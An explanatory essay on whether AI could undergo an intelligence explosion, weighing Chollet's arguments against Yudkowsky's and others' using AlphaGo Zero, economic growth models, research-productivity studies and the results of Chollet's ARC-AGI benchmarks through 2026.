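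One of Yudkowsky's own examples shows that a general learner can still learn slowly if it starts with strong expectations. Discussing Chollet's scenario of a human brain in an octopus's body, he suggested that the part of the brain that controls movement might work like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. Such a rule starts with a 73/100 probability of heads and adjusts it after each flip. Yudkowsky thought another thousand flips could be enough to learn that a coin lands heads only 7% of the time. By the formula, the estimate would still be 13% after 1,000 flips, and it would take about 10,000 to fall to 7.7%.

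### Specialized brains

Yudkowsky did not think the octopus example mattered much. People can learn to drive cars and fly aircraft, which evolution never prepared them for, and he expected they could also learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a set of controls, or write a machine learning program to do it for them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* added that brains are less rigid than Chollet assumed, since monkeys had learned to use an extra colour after gene therapy on their eyes.

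He had a similar answer about children who grow up in the wild. The visual cortex does not develop properly without light, but this doesn't mean that light contains the instructions for seeing. Brains can evolve to depend on anything that is always present. Human children have almost always grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop without them. The children's failure to develop shows that people need company to become intelligent, but not how much of their intelligence comes from it, or whether an engineer could supply it another way.

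Chollet had the stronger case on one point, because every AI system of 2017 was narrow and his critics could not point to a machine with general intelligence. But his argument relied too heavily on the word "specialized." Another LessWrong commenter noted that one could describe even a runaway self-improving AI as highly specialized in the problem of being a self-improving AI.

The dispute resumed in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta after years as one of its leading AI researchers, said that there was "no such thing as general intelligence", because human intelligence is itself specialized. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, his example was chess, which people play badly because they cannot remember enough possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence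 with universal intelligence. He said that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but that the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. This test is too easy to distinguish good learners from bad ones, because a home computer with unlimited time and memory could also pass it by trying every possible program.

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, as Chollet had, and argue that people feel general only because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. By their standard, even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess, because it is easy to write a program that plays much better. They recommend specialization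 because a system with limited energy and computing power does better when it concentrates on fewer tasks.

Yet they propose that AI should aim for a system that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do. If AI research is important, such a system could learn to do it better than its makers, so their version of claim 1 also allows an intelligence explosion.

### The argument from human limits

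Chollet argued that claim 2 must be true because geniuses have not taken over the world. Aaronson replied by naming Newton, Einstein and John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and design early computers. These are good counterexamples to Chollet's statement that exceptional people don't solve major outstanding problems, but they don't answer the rest of his argument, since none of the three took over the world and all of them built on the work of others.

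Yudkowsky's main reply was that human brains are too much alike for the best of them to show what is possible. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, and it could not have contained complex machinery that theirs lack. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten. Natural selection could do little to spread an ability that rare, so any complex ability that people have must be one that nearly everyone has, and geniuses differ from other people in the details.

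He also asked what von Neumann's life was evidence for. An observation supports one theory over another only if it is more likely under that theory. Von Neumann had a normal-sized human brain. He would probably have achieved about as much as he did whether a mind 100 times larger than his, and a million times faster, could transform the world or could achieve very little. His life is therefore weak evidence either way, though not quite worthless. If achievement barely rose with ability among people, that would be some reason to expect less from abilities beyond the human range.

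Yudkowsky thought a comparison between species was more useful. The smartest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but it doesn't follow that no human could walk on the Moon. Chollet could answer that people reached the Moon through thousands of years of accumulated culture, and that a person who grew up alone in the jungle would not have got there either. That is true, but chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned to talk or do arithmetic as children do, so culture is of little use to a brain that cannot absorb it. Claim 2 would fail if a better mind achieved much more in the same surroundings, and a child's mind clearly does.

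Chollet could still point to the word "now" and argue that brains were perhaps the limit for chimpanzees, while tools, data and opportunities are the limit for people today. He wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers. He guessed that progress might speed up 50 times, compared with 5 times at most if the computers were 1,000 times faster and the researchers were unchanged.

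These guesses imply an elasticity of about 0.57 for the speed of thought and 0.23 for the speed of computers. Yudkowsky had no data for them, but Chollet's argument requires the elasticity for thought to be close to zero. That is hard to believe of a field where people spent much of their time reading, writing code and deciding what to try next. Yudkowsky's guesses also partly support Chollet, because the sped-up researchers would lose 95% of their advantage to waiting. On the evidence of 2017, both brains and surroundings limited progress, and Chollet was wrong to dismiss the limit set by brains.

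### What AlphaGo Zero added

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from records of human games before it played against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. In October 2017, a month before Chollet's essay, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind announced its successor, AlphaGo Zero, in the *Nature* paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*.

AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and random moves. Its single neural network takes a board position and estimates a probability for each possible move and who will win. Before each move in training, the program used the network to explore 1,600 lines of play. This search usually found better moves than the network suggested on its own, so the program trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winners of its games. The improved network then made the next search better. After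 three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

The result impressed Aaronson. He wrote that ten years earlier it had been far from obvious that known methods, with faster computers and more data, would beat everyone at Go without learning from any human games. He thought honesty required people to change their minds in response, and he now ranked the risks of AI not far behind those of climate change and nuclear war. He still didn't know how much more of human thought computers would match with greater computing power, and he found Chollet's certainty as unjustified as the opposite certainty of the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

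Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero against Chollet's first two claims. He argued that no person, not even von Neumann, could have reinvented Go strategy alone and then beaten the best players, so the limits of human ability are not, in general, the limits of what a mind can do. He also saw no sharp line between Go and the broader problems that people solve, and therefore no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" could not overtake people at reasoning and scientific investigation in the same way. He added that humanity had also taught itself, since it "didn't learn from aliens".

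His first conclusion is sound, because one exception refutes a general rule. The second is much weaker. Go has fixed rules, so a computer can simulate it perfectly and work out who has won. This let AlphaGo Zero play about 19 games a second, and in three days it played more games than a person playing ten a day could play in 1,300 years. A biologist cannot run experiments at that speed, and no program can check whether a new scientific theory is true or a question is worth asking. Humanity did teach itself science, but it had to learn from the real world, and it took thousands of years.

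Some kinds of research are more like Go than others. A computer can check a formal proof or test whether a program runs faster, so an AI can practice mathematics and parts of AI research many times without a person judging each attempt. In December 2017, DeepMind reported that its program AlphaZero had mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi using nearly the same method as the company's earlier Go program. This counted against Chollet's view that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. But AlphaZero needed a separate network and a perfect simulator for each game.

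Researchers later found an odd weakness in Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which first appeared in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that also learned through self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it. Its main trick was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, and then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo usually didn't defend the ring until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15 with it in 2023, without a computer's help during play.

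The weakness has been hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. Two trained the program on attacks of this kind, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which used another version of the same trick.

These results weaken Yudkowsky's claim that AlphaGo Zero could "waltz past all human knowledge of Go", but they do not show that human ability sets the limit, since the best programs still beat every professional who plays normally. KataGo had played millions of games, but hardly any against an opponent that built such rings, and it did not discover on its own a danger that a competent amateur can see. The amount of experience is therefore not the only question that the ladder of predictors leaves open. A machine that taught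 itself to do research might likewise be far better than people at the problems it had practised on, yet fail at simple ones it had never set itself.

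## The dispute over whether self-improving systems grow linearly

Chollet argued that a machine that was good at research might still improve itself only slowly, based on his claims about self-improving systems in general (claim 4) and about science (claim 5). Yudkowsky and Barak objected. Economists have fitted growth curves to many of the relevant records and found linear, exponential or faster-than-exponential growth, depending on what they measured and over how long.

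### The answer from world GDP

Chollet denied that any complex real-world system grows exponentially. In his reply, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky thought "a single glance at world GDP" was enough to refute this. World output has grown by a few percent a year for decades, which is exponential growth. He added that GDP cannot be an isolated exception, because when an economy grows exponentially, inputs such as food, metal, energy and skilled workers must keep up, or people must find a way to do without them. People look for bottlenecks and often get past them, which is why the economy did not stop growing in 1200 for lack of wheat.

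This refutes claim 4 as Chollet worded it, and so does part of his own argument for claim 5. He held that the numbers of scientists and computers had grown exponentially for decades, and complex real-world systems produced both.

GDP is much weaker evidence for an explosion, because growth of a few percent a year is too slow to count as one. Total output also rises when there are more people, even if nobody has a new idea. World output has grown about eightfold since 1960 and population about 2.7-fold, so output per person has only tripled. Some of that increase came from investment in machines, buildings and roads rather than better technology.

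Getting past a bottleneck can also take a long time. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti find that fast-improving machines account for much of past US productivity growth, but argue that the slowest-improving tasks hold back the whole economy.

### Fast and slow feedback loops

Chollet argued that people had been using their tools to build better tools for thousands of years, so better brains would not change the process much. Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "precedented, therefore harmless". He compared it to not worrying about supernovas because hydrogen bombs also release enormous heat by fusing light elements, and governments have managed to control those bombs.

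He made a similar point about fission bombs, in which neutrons release more neutrons. A bomb has a feedback loop, as Chollet's empires and investors do, but each cycle takes about a hundred-millionth of a second. In the growth equation, a bomb and a savings account can both have p = 1 and differ only in k, the overall speed. The bomb's growth is also S-shaped, because the reaction stops once the fuel has blown itself apart. Growth that follows an S-curve can therefore still be dangerous, and new feedback loops can run much faster than past ones.

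But the comparison is not evidence that AI would improve quickly, since nobody in 2017 had measured k or p for AI. Chollet also gave reasons why older systems slowed down, and the history of those systems is relevant if AI would face the same obstacles.

### What linear growth requires

Linear growth requires p = 0, so frictions would have to cancel the feedback exactly, as in Benthall's argument about recalcitrance. A p between 0 and 1 fits diminishing returns better and still rules out an explosion in the economists' strict sense, so Chollet could have made the much safer claim that p is below 1. His critics needed p above 1 for a strict explosion, or p close to 1 and a large k for growth that people would experience as an explosion.

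Science is a more complicated case, because the effort going into it has grown as well. If S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, the growth equation becomes

dA/dt = k·S·A^p.

If effort S grows by n percent a year and p is below 1, A eventually grows exponentially at n/(1 − p) percent a year. For example, if p = −1, 4% annual growth in S produces 2% annual growth in A. No fixed value of p turns exponentially growing effort into lasting linear progress. For progress to stay linear, difficulty has to rise faster than any power of A.

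Chollet had an answer of this kind. He told Fridman in the 2019 interview that further progress in a field gets "exponentially more difficult". In the form of an equation, this is

dA/dt = k·S·e^(−cA),

where c sets how quickly problems get harder. If S grows exponentially at rate n, A settles onto a straight line with slope n/c. This needs no lucky cancellation. When progress runs ahead of the line, the problems get harder and slow it down, and when it falls behind, the growing effort catches up.

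So exponentially growing effort can produce linear progress for a long time. But this result depends on effort growing at a steady rate for outside reasons, whereas a self-improving AI would add to the effort as it got better. If effort rises with the AI's ability A as S = e^(mA), the pace of improvement is k·e^((m − c)A), which is constant only when m and c are equal. Progress keeps slowing down if m is smaller than c, and A becomes infinite in a finite time if m is larger. Therefore, even if Chollet's model describes science correctly, it doesn't show that self-improving AI would progress linearly.

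### Whether science is linear

Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that recent science had progressed linearly, but blamed human institutions. He thought bureaucracies obstructed research and that a single unified AI would not have this problem. He also pointed out that each new person has to learn everything from the beginning, whereas a computer can copy what another has learned. He allowed that physics might be running out of discoveries, but said existing technology was still far from physical limits.

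Barak disagreed with Chollet more directly. He thought scientific progress had been accelerating because scientists use their discoveries to make further ones. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. He also thought that simulating even average people, in greater numbers and at greater speed, would accelerate discovery. He did not offer a measurement. His examples show that science has a feedback loop, which Chollet accepted, but not that the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems.

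Chollet gave his fullest defence of claim 5 in 2019. He argued that people who call scientific progress exponential are counting papers and patents, which mostly measure how many people work in science. He thought it better to measure the importance of the problems scientists solve. He cited work by the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, who, as Chollet described it, had asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. If progress were exponential, the total significance of each decade's discoveries should have kept rising, but Chollet said it had stayed flat in physics, biology and medicine. He guessed that deep learning followed the same pattern, with more papers each year, less significance in each, and a roughly linear total.

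He added the cost of equipment to longer training and harder coordination. That cost keeps rising because scientists have already done the easy experiments. Yudkowsky's reply deals well with training and perhaps with coordination, which both depend partly on how human brains work, but it doesn't address the experiments. A machine would also start after people had made the easy discoveries, and it would still have to wait for a telescope or a clinical trial.

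The flat graphs are harder to interpret than Chollet suggested. If experts rate a discovery by how much it changed its field, they are judging something like a percentage change, and a flat graph means exponential progress. If they instead rate how much it added to all human knowledge, a flat graph means linear progress. The ratings cannot settle the dispute because significance has no standard unit.

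### How the unit decides the answer

Chess shows how much depends on the unit. Players have Elo ratings, which are designed so that a player's expected score against an opponent rated D points lower is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The ratio of the two players' expected scores, or the odds, is 10^(D/400), so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

Suppose a chess program gains 50 Elo points a year, and starts 400 points below an opponent whose strength never changes.

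| Year | Elo difference | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 16 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 24 | +800 | 100 | 99% |

The program improves linearly in Elo. Its odds multiply by ten every eight years, which is exponential growth, and its expected score follows an S-curve that levels off at 100%. Chollet could cite the program's Elo rating and expected score as examples of "linear or sigmoidal improvement", while Yudkowsky could cite the same program's odds as a counterexample.

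If the odds became infinite at a definite date, the Elo rating would become infinite on the same date. The strict definition of an explosion therefore depends less on the choice of unit than the words "linear" and "exponential" do. The time each further step takes also helps show whether progress is accelerating. A program that needs eight years for each 400 points is not accelerating on either scale, but one that needs eight years, then four, then two clearly is.

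The most useful unit for measuring a self-improving system tracks how much faster the system can make its next improvement. Neither Elo nor the significance of discoveries does this. A program's strength at chess, for instance, is almost no guide to its ability to write a better chess program.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Economists usually count ideas by their effect on growth. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. Research productivity would stay constant if a constant number of researchers could sustain exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of college-educated men, so spending on equipment counts as the number of people the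 same money could have hired.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. The number grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. The fall is 8-fold if they count only the share of each firm's research that went to semiconductors, as estimated from its patents, and about 350-fold if they count only research at Intel and AMD.

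Bloom and colleagues found declines in research productivity in almost every other area they studied. Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity fell 41-fold. In cancer research, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Cancer research had become more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas can also get easier to find for a while.

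They also estimated β, the percentage by which research productivity falls when a technology improves by one percent. With research effort held fixed, the feedback strength p is 1 − β.

| Case | β | p with fixed effort |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 3.4 | −2.4 |

These two values imply very different progress when research effort is constant. If chipmakers had kept their effort at its 1971 level, p = 0.8 implies that the number of transistors on a chip would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014. That is far more than the 16-fold rise that linear progress would have produced, but far less than the roughly 3 million-fold rise from doubling every two years, which took exponentially growing effort. In the wider economy, constant effort would have produced progress slower than linear. Starting from growth of 1.5% a year, productivity would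 take nearly 190 years to double, compared with 67 years if it grew linearly.

The estimates support Chollet's view that growth needs more and more effort, and they fit an exponent below 1. They do not cover the case where the technology itself supplies the effort. If research effort rose in proportion to A^s, p would be 1 − β + s. For p to exceed 1, s would then have to be above 0.2 for progress in chips and above 3.4 for the economy as a whole.

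All this depends on measuring an idea by the percentage growth it causes. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) repeat the transistor calculation in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, assuming instead that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers, so on this assumption research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

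Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit and that their finding is about exponential growth, which does take more and more research to sustain. This defends their result well but doesn't justify their title. Guzey and colleagues also showed that the original study had switched units, measuring medical progress by added years of life rather than by percentage growth. They concluded that nobody has a good enough measure to know whether ideas are getting easier or harder to find.

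Patents are another possible unit. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed patenting by US firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research input had risen on average. A firm's patent growth also predicted its growth in output per worker about as well as before. The part of that growth not explained by patents had declined.

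If patents are a fair measure of ideas, the slowdown does not come from a shortage of discoveries, contrary to Chollet's explanation. Dividing patent counts by research input also partly answers his 2019 objection that the counts measure only how much people spend. But a count weights trivial and major patents equally, so the rise could mean that firms now patent smaller ideas.

### Productivity growth in a straight line

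The best evidence for Chollet's linear claim comes from total factor productivity (TFP), which economists calculate by taking the growth in output and subtracting the part that comes from added labour and capital. They usually assume that TFP grows by a constant percentage each year. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argued that it grows by a constant amount instead.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested this with US data from 1890 to 2022. They compared a linear model, in which total factor productivity (TFP) is expected to grow by a steady amount, with an exponential model, in which it is expected to grow by a steady percentage. Both models let the trend drift over time. They initially gave the linear model a 10% chance of being the better one, but by the end of the record its probability was close to 100%. In ten-year forecasts using only the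 data up to a given year, the linear model's typical error was 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the exponential model, on a scale where TFP in 1890 is 1. The linear model also had smaller errors in 22 of the 23 countries they studied.

By their account, if US productivity was 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. Growth was 2.5% at first but only about 1% after 60 years, because the same yearly increase was being added to a larger total. They conclude that the feedback strength is close to zero for the economy as a whole. This doesn't conflict with Bloom and colleagues' value of −2.4, which is calculated with research effort held fixed. Productivity rose in a nearly straight line while effort grew exponentially, as Chollet described.

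The test does not rule out some feedback. Jones and colleagues compared p = 0 with p = 1, and say they could not reject models that curve less than the exponential one. Starting from the same 2.5% growth in 1947, productivity in 2019 would be 2.8 times its 1947 level with p = 0, about 3.1 times with p = 0.25 and about 6 times with p = 1. The first two are hard to tell apart in noisy data.

Philippon also found that productivity's yearly increase grew in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, so productivity has accelerated over several centuries. Someone who had studied only the years from 1830 to 1930 would have found a straight line and badly underestimated later productivity. In the US data, with productivity in 1890 set to 1, the yearly increase rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950. A second 2026 version of the study uses the narrower phrase "conditionally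 additive" for US growth.

TFP is a poor measure of discovery. Guzey and colleagues point out that US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its output per person had doubled. Recessions and badly run companies can lower TFP while science advances, and free products such as Wikipedia barely count toward it. The linear trend is therefore good evidence of how fast economies become more productive, but weaker evidence of how fast science progresses.

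### Twelve thousand years of growth

Over much longer periods, economic growth looks faster than exponential. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes the usual explanation, which is that more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. He considers the historical record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with this account.

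The economist Brad DeLong has estimated world output from prehistory onwards. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that the percentage growth rate in DeLong's figures rises roughly in proportion to the size of the economy. That corresponds to p = 2, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion.

Ben Garfinkel questioned this pattern in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). The argument that followed was partly about whether growth had sped up continuously or in a few separate jumps, as Hanson had suggested in his debate with Yudkowsky. One commenter on the post objected that growth can run away even if its rate does not rise in full proportion to output. The commenter's estimate for the period since 10,000 BCE corresponded to p of about 1.55, at which each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take a finite time, a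 little over three times the length of the first.

Roodman (2026) fitted a model of accelerating growth, with random shocks, to world output since 10,000 BCE. In the fitted model, output almost certainly becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than standard growth theory suggests, not as a simple forecast.

Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. If the model had the right amount of randomness, only about a fifth of them should fall there. One possible reason is that the early figures are too smooth. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, and modern estimates for such dates rest mostly on rough guesses about population.

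The acceleration has also stopped, at least for now. Scott Alexander, in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, notes that the doubling time of the world economy fell for most of history, on a trend that pointed to infinite output in the early 21st century. World growth was about 5% a year in the 1960s, and the economy has since grown about eightfold. With p = 1.55, growth should have risen to about 16% a year, but it has recently been about 3%. In a model with random shocks, like Roodman's, the slowdown could result from a long run of bad luck, so it does not refute the model outright, but it counts against reading the curve as a law.

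Population is the most likely explanation. For most of history, extra output fed more people, some of whom had new ideas. In the twentieth century, people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and the growth rate of the world's population has fallen by more than half since the 1960s. Higher output no longer automatically leads to more researchers. It might again if machines could do research, because a growing economy could build more of them.

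## Chollet's later definition and tests of intelligence, 2019 to 2026

A machine that did research would have to solve problems that nobody had prepared it for. Chollet's 2017 essay offered no way to measure this ability, and its claim 1, that there is no general intelligence, was largely a matter of definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet made the question testable by defining intelligence in terms of how efficiently a system learns and publishing a test made up of puzzles for comparing machines with people. By November 2026, the best AI model scored above 95% on all three versions of the test.

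### Skill and intelligence

Chollet distinguished skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. He thought AI researchers had been measuring skill when they should have been measuring intelligence. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have used some general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a machine, because its developers can give it skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enormous amounts of practice.

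For example, OpenAI Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet's extreme case was a program that stores a good move for every situation it has seen and responds to a new situation with the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game but would be almost unable to cope with anything new.

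His formula corrects for this. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

and its intelligence is its average score over a chosen range of tasks. Value is how much weight the task deserves, which Chollet regarded as subjective. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far a good solution differs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training. Chollet measured the last three as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

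Suppose this shortest program is 100 bits long and three systems end up equally good at the task, with value and skill both set to 1. The first two systems each start with 10 bits of relevant knowledge. The first learns the missing 90 bits as soon as it sees them. The second has to see much of the information repeatedly, so its experience adds up to 240 bits. The third system's programmers wrote the whole solution into it in advance.

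| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ready-made solution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third system scores zero even though it does the task perfectly, because it had nothing left to learn. Nobody can calculate such scores exactly, since no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet therefore designed a test meant to keep priors and experience roughly equal for people and machines.

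### General intelligence as a matter of degree

In 2019 Chollet described general intelligence as a spectrum, rather than denying that it exists, as he had earlier. A system ranks higher if it can learn a wider range of tasks or needs less information to learn them. He still considered people specialized. For instance, they are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. He also accepted his critics' objection that the No Free Lunch theorem averages over problems unlike those of our universe.

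His most important concession was that there is no reason to assume human efficiency is an upper bound. He wrote that engineers might build systems that generalize better than people or learn a wider range of tasks, and that such systems would be more intelligent. This is close to Yudkowsky's view that generality comes in degrees. In this form, claim 1 is no longer an objection to an intelligence explosion, so Chollet's case has to rest on his other four claims.

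*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, welcomes the definition but doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence. Chollet had not claimed that it did. He offered the definition as a useful target for researchers and acknowledged that many others could be valid.

### How an ARC puzzle works

Chollet named his test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them secret. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each pair made up of an input and an output, and then a new input. The solver must work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs and apply it to the new grid. The puzzles involve no language and rely on knowledge that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as that objects hold together, that agents have goals, and how small numbers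 and simple shapes work.

The programmer Simon Willison, who collects Chollet's posts on his blog, describes one that defeated an advanced AI model in 2024. A person might solve it like this:

1. The input grids contain a few single blue squares and several larger rectangles. The person sees each rectangle as one object instead of as many separate squares.
2. In the outputs, a line joins the single blue squares, and some of the rectangles have turned blue.
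3. The person compares the rectangles that changed with those that did not, and notices that the line passes through the ones that changed.
4. They check this rule against the other examples.
5. They draw the line on the new grid and colour every rectangle that it crosses.

The solver has to produce the whole output grid, including its height and width, and a single wrong square counts as a failure. The 2019 rules allowed three attempts. Because every puzzle has its own rule, practice on one should help little with the next.

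### From GPT-3 to o3

Language models did very badly on ARC-AGI-1 at first. Chollet reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Programs designed for the puzzles did better but also improved slowly. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version, puts the best score at 20% in 2020 and about 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold over that period. A competition later in 2024 raised the record to 55.5%. Two people who tried the secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

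Chollet thought language models failed because they relied on memory. In 2023 he compared them to databases of programs that users search with prompts, and thought capping their size was as pointless as capping the size of databases. In February 2024 he called them "a big curve fit to a very large dataset", useful for known tasks but unable to adapt to new ones.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 75.7% on hidden puzzles within a spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. Running the cheaper setting on the 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 a puzzle. OpenAI did not disclose the cost of the larger run, but Willison estimated it at about $1.15 million, or nearly $2,900 a puzzle.

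Chollet had seen the results in advance. He called them a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would need to change. He guessed that o3 used a language model to guide a search through many chains of reasoning, much as AlphaZero searches through moves. This resembles the approach he had recommended in 2019, generating many candidate programs and keeping the ones that fit the examples. If o3 did work this way, he was right that bigger language models alone would not have solved ARC. But o3 was still built on a language model, and it came only ten months after his "curve fit" remark.

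Chollet did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it failed some very easy puzzles. He thought o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, which was then in development, while a smart person would score over 95%. In January 2025 he wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed only "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and gave little indication of how close a system was to human intelligence.

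He had expected a solution to mean much more than that. In 2019 he suggested that a human-level ARC solver could learn, from a few demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like intelligence. He warned that this was speculative and might prove completely wrong, so he was entitled to change his mind. But if a test is treated as weaker evidence of intelligence once a machine passes it, its results can do little to refute claim 1.

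### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

In March 2025 ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2. It has the same format as its predecessor, but its puzzles are harder to solve by brute computing power. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that some ordinary people can solve each puzzle, but not that any one person could solve them all.

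The best entry in the 2025 competition, which ended that November, scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with a system that scored 91.25%. Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware, but the large commercial models did not, and they improved sooner. When the third version appeared in March 2026, The Decoder already described the first two as effectively saturated.

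ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with hundreds of small turn-based games. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player receives no instructions, rules or stated goal. It has to learn by trial and error what each action does, what the objects are and what counts as winning.

Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. In late July, Claude Opus 5 led with 30.2%, and by September GPT-6 had a nearly perfect score. The table uses Chollet's figures for the three oldest models and ARC Prize's *Results* for the others.

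| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – | – |
| o3, larger run | December 2024 | 87.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
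| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

AI took about five years to come close to human level on the first version, about a year on the second and less than six months on the third. These times do not measure how fast AI progress was accelerating, because the tests differ and companies were spending far more on AI by the end.

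Part of the jump on ARC-AGI-3 came from a change in how models took the test. GPT-5.6 had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but did badly at the test's simple games. OpenAI's engineers found that the test software was discarding the model's reasoning after each move. The model's score tripled when they let it keep that reasoning and condense long histories, as OpenAI describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

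ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down from one move to the next. In the second, it also keeps its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger GPT-6.2 model, scores 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the second. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best standard score, 81.2%. The standard setup is better for comparing models with one another because it treats every company's model alike. The second is better for comparing models with people, who also remember their reasoning between moves.

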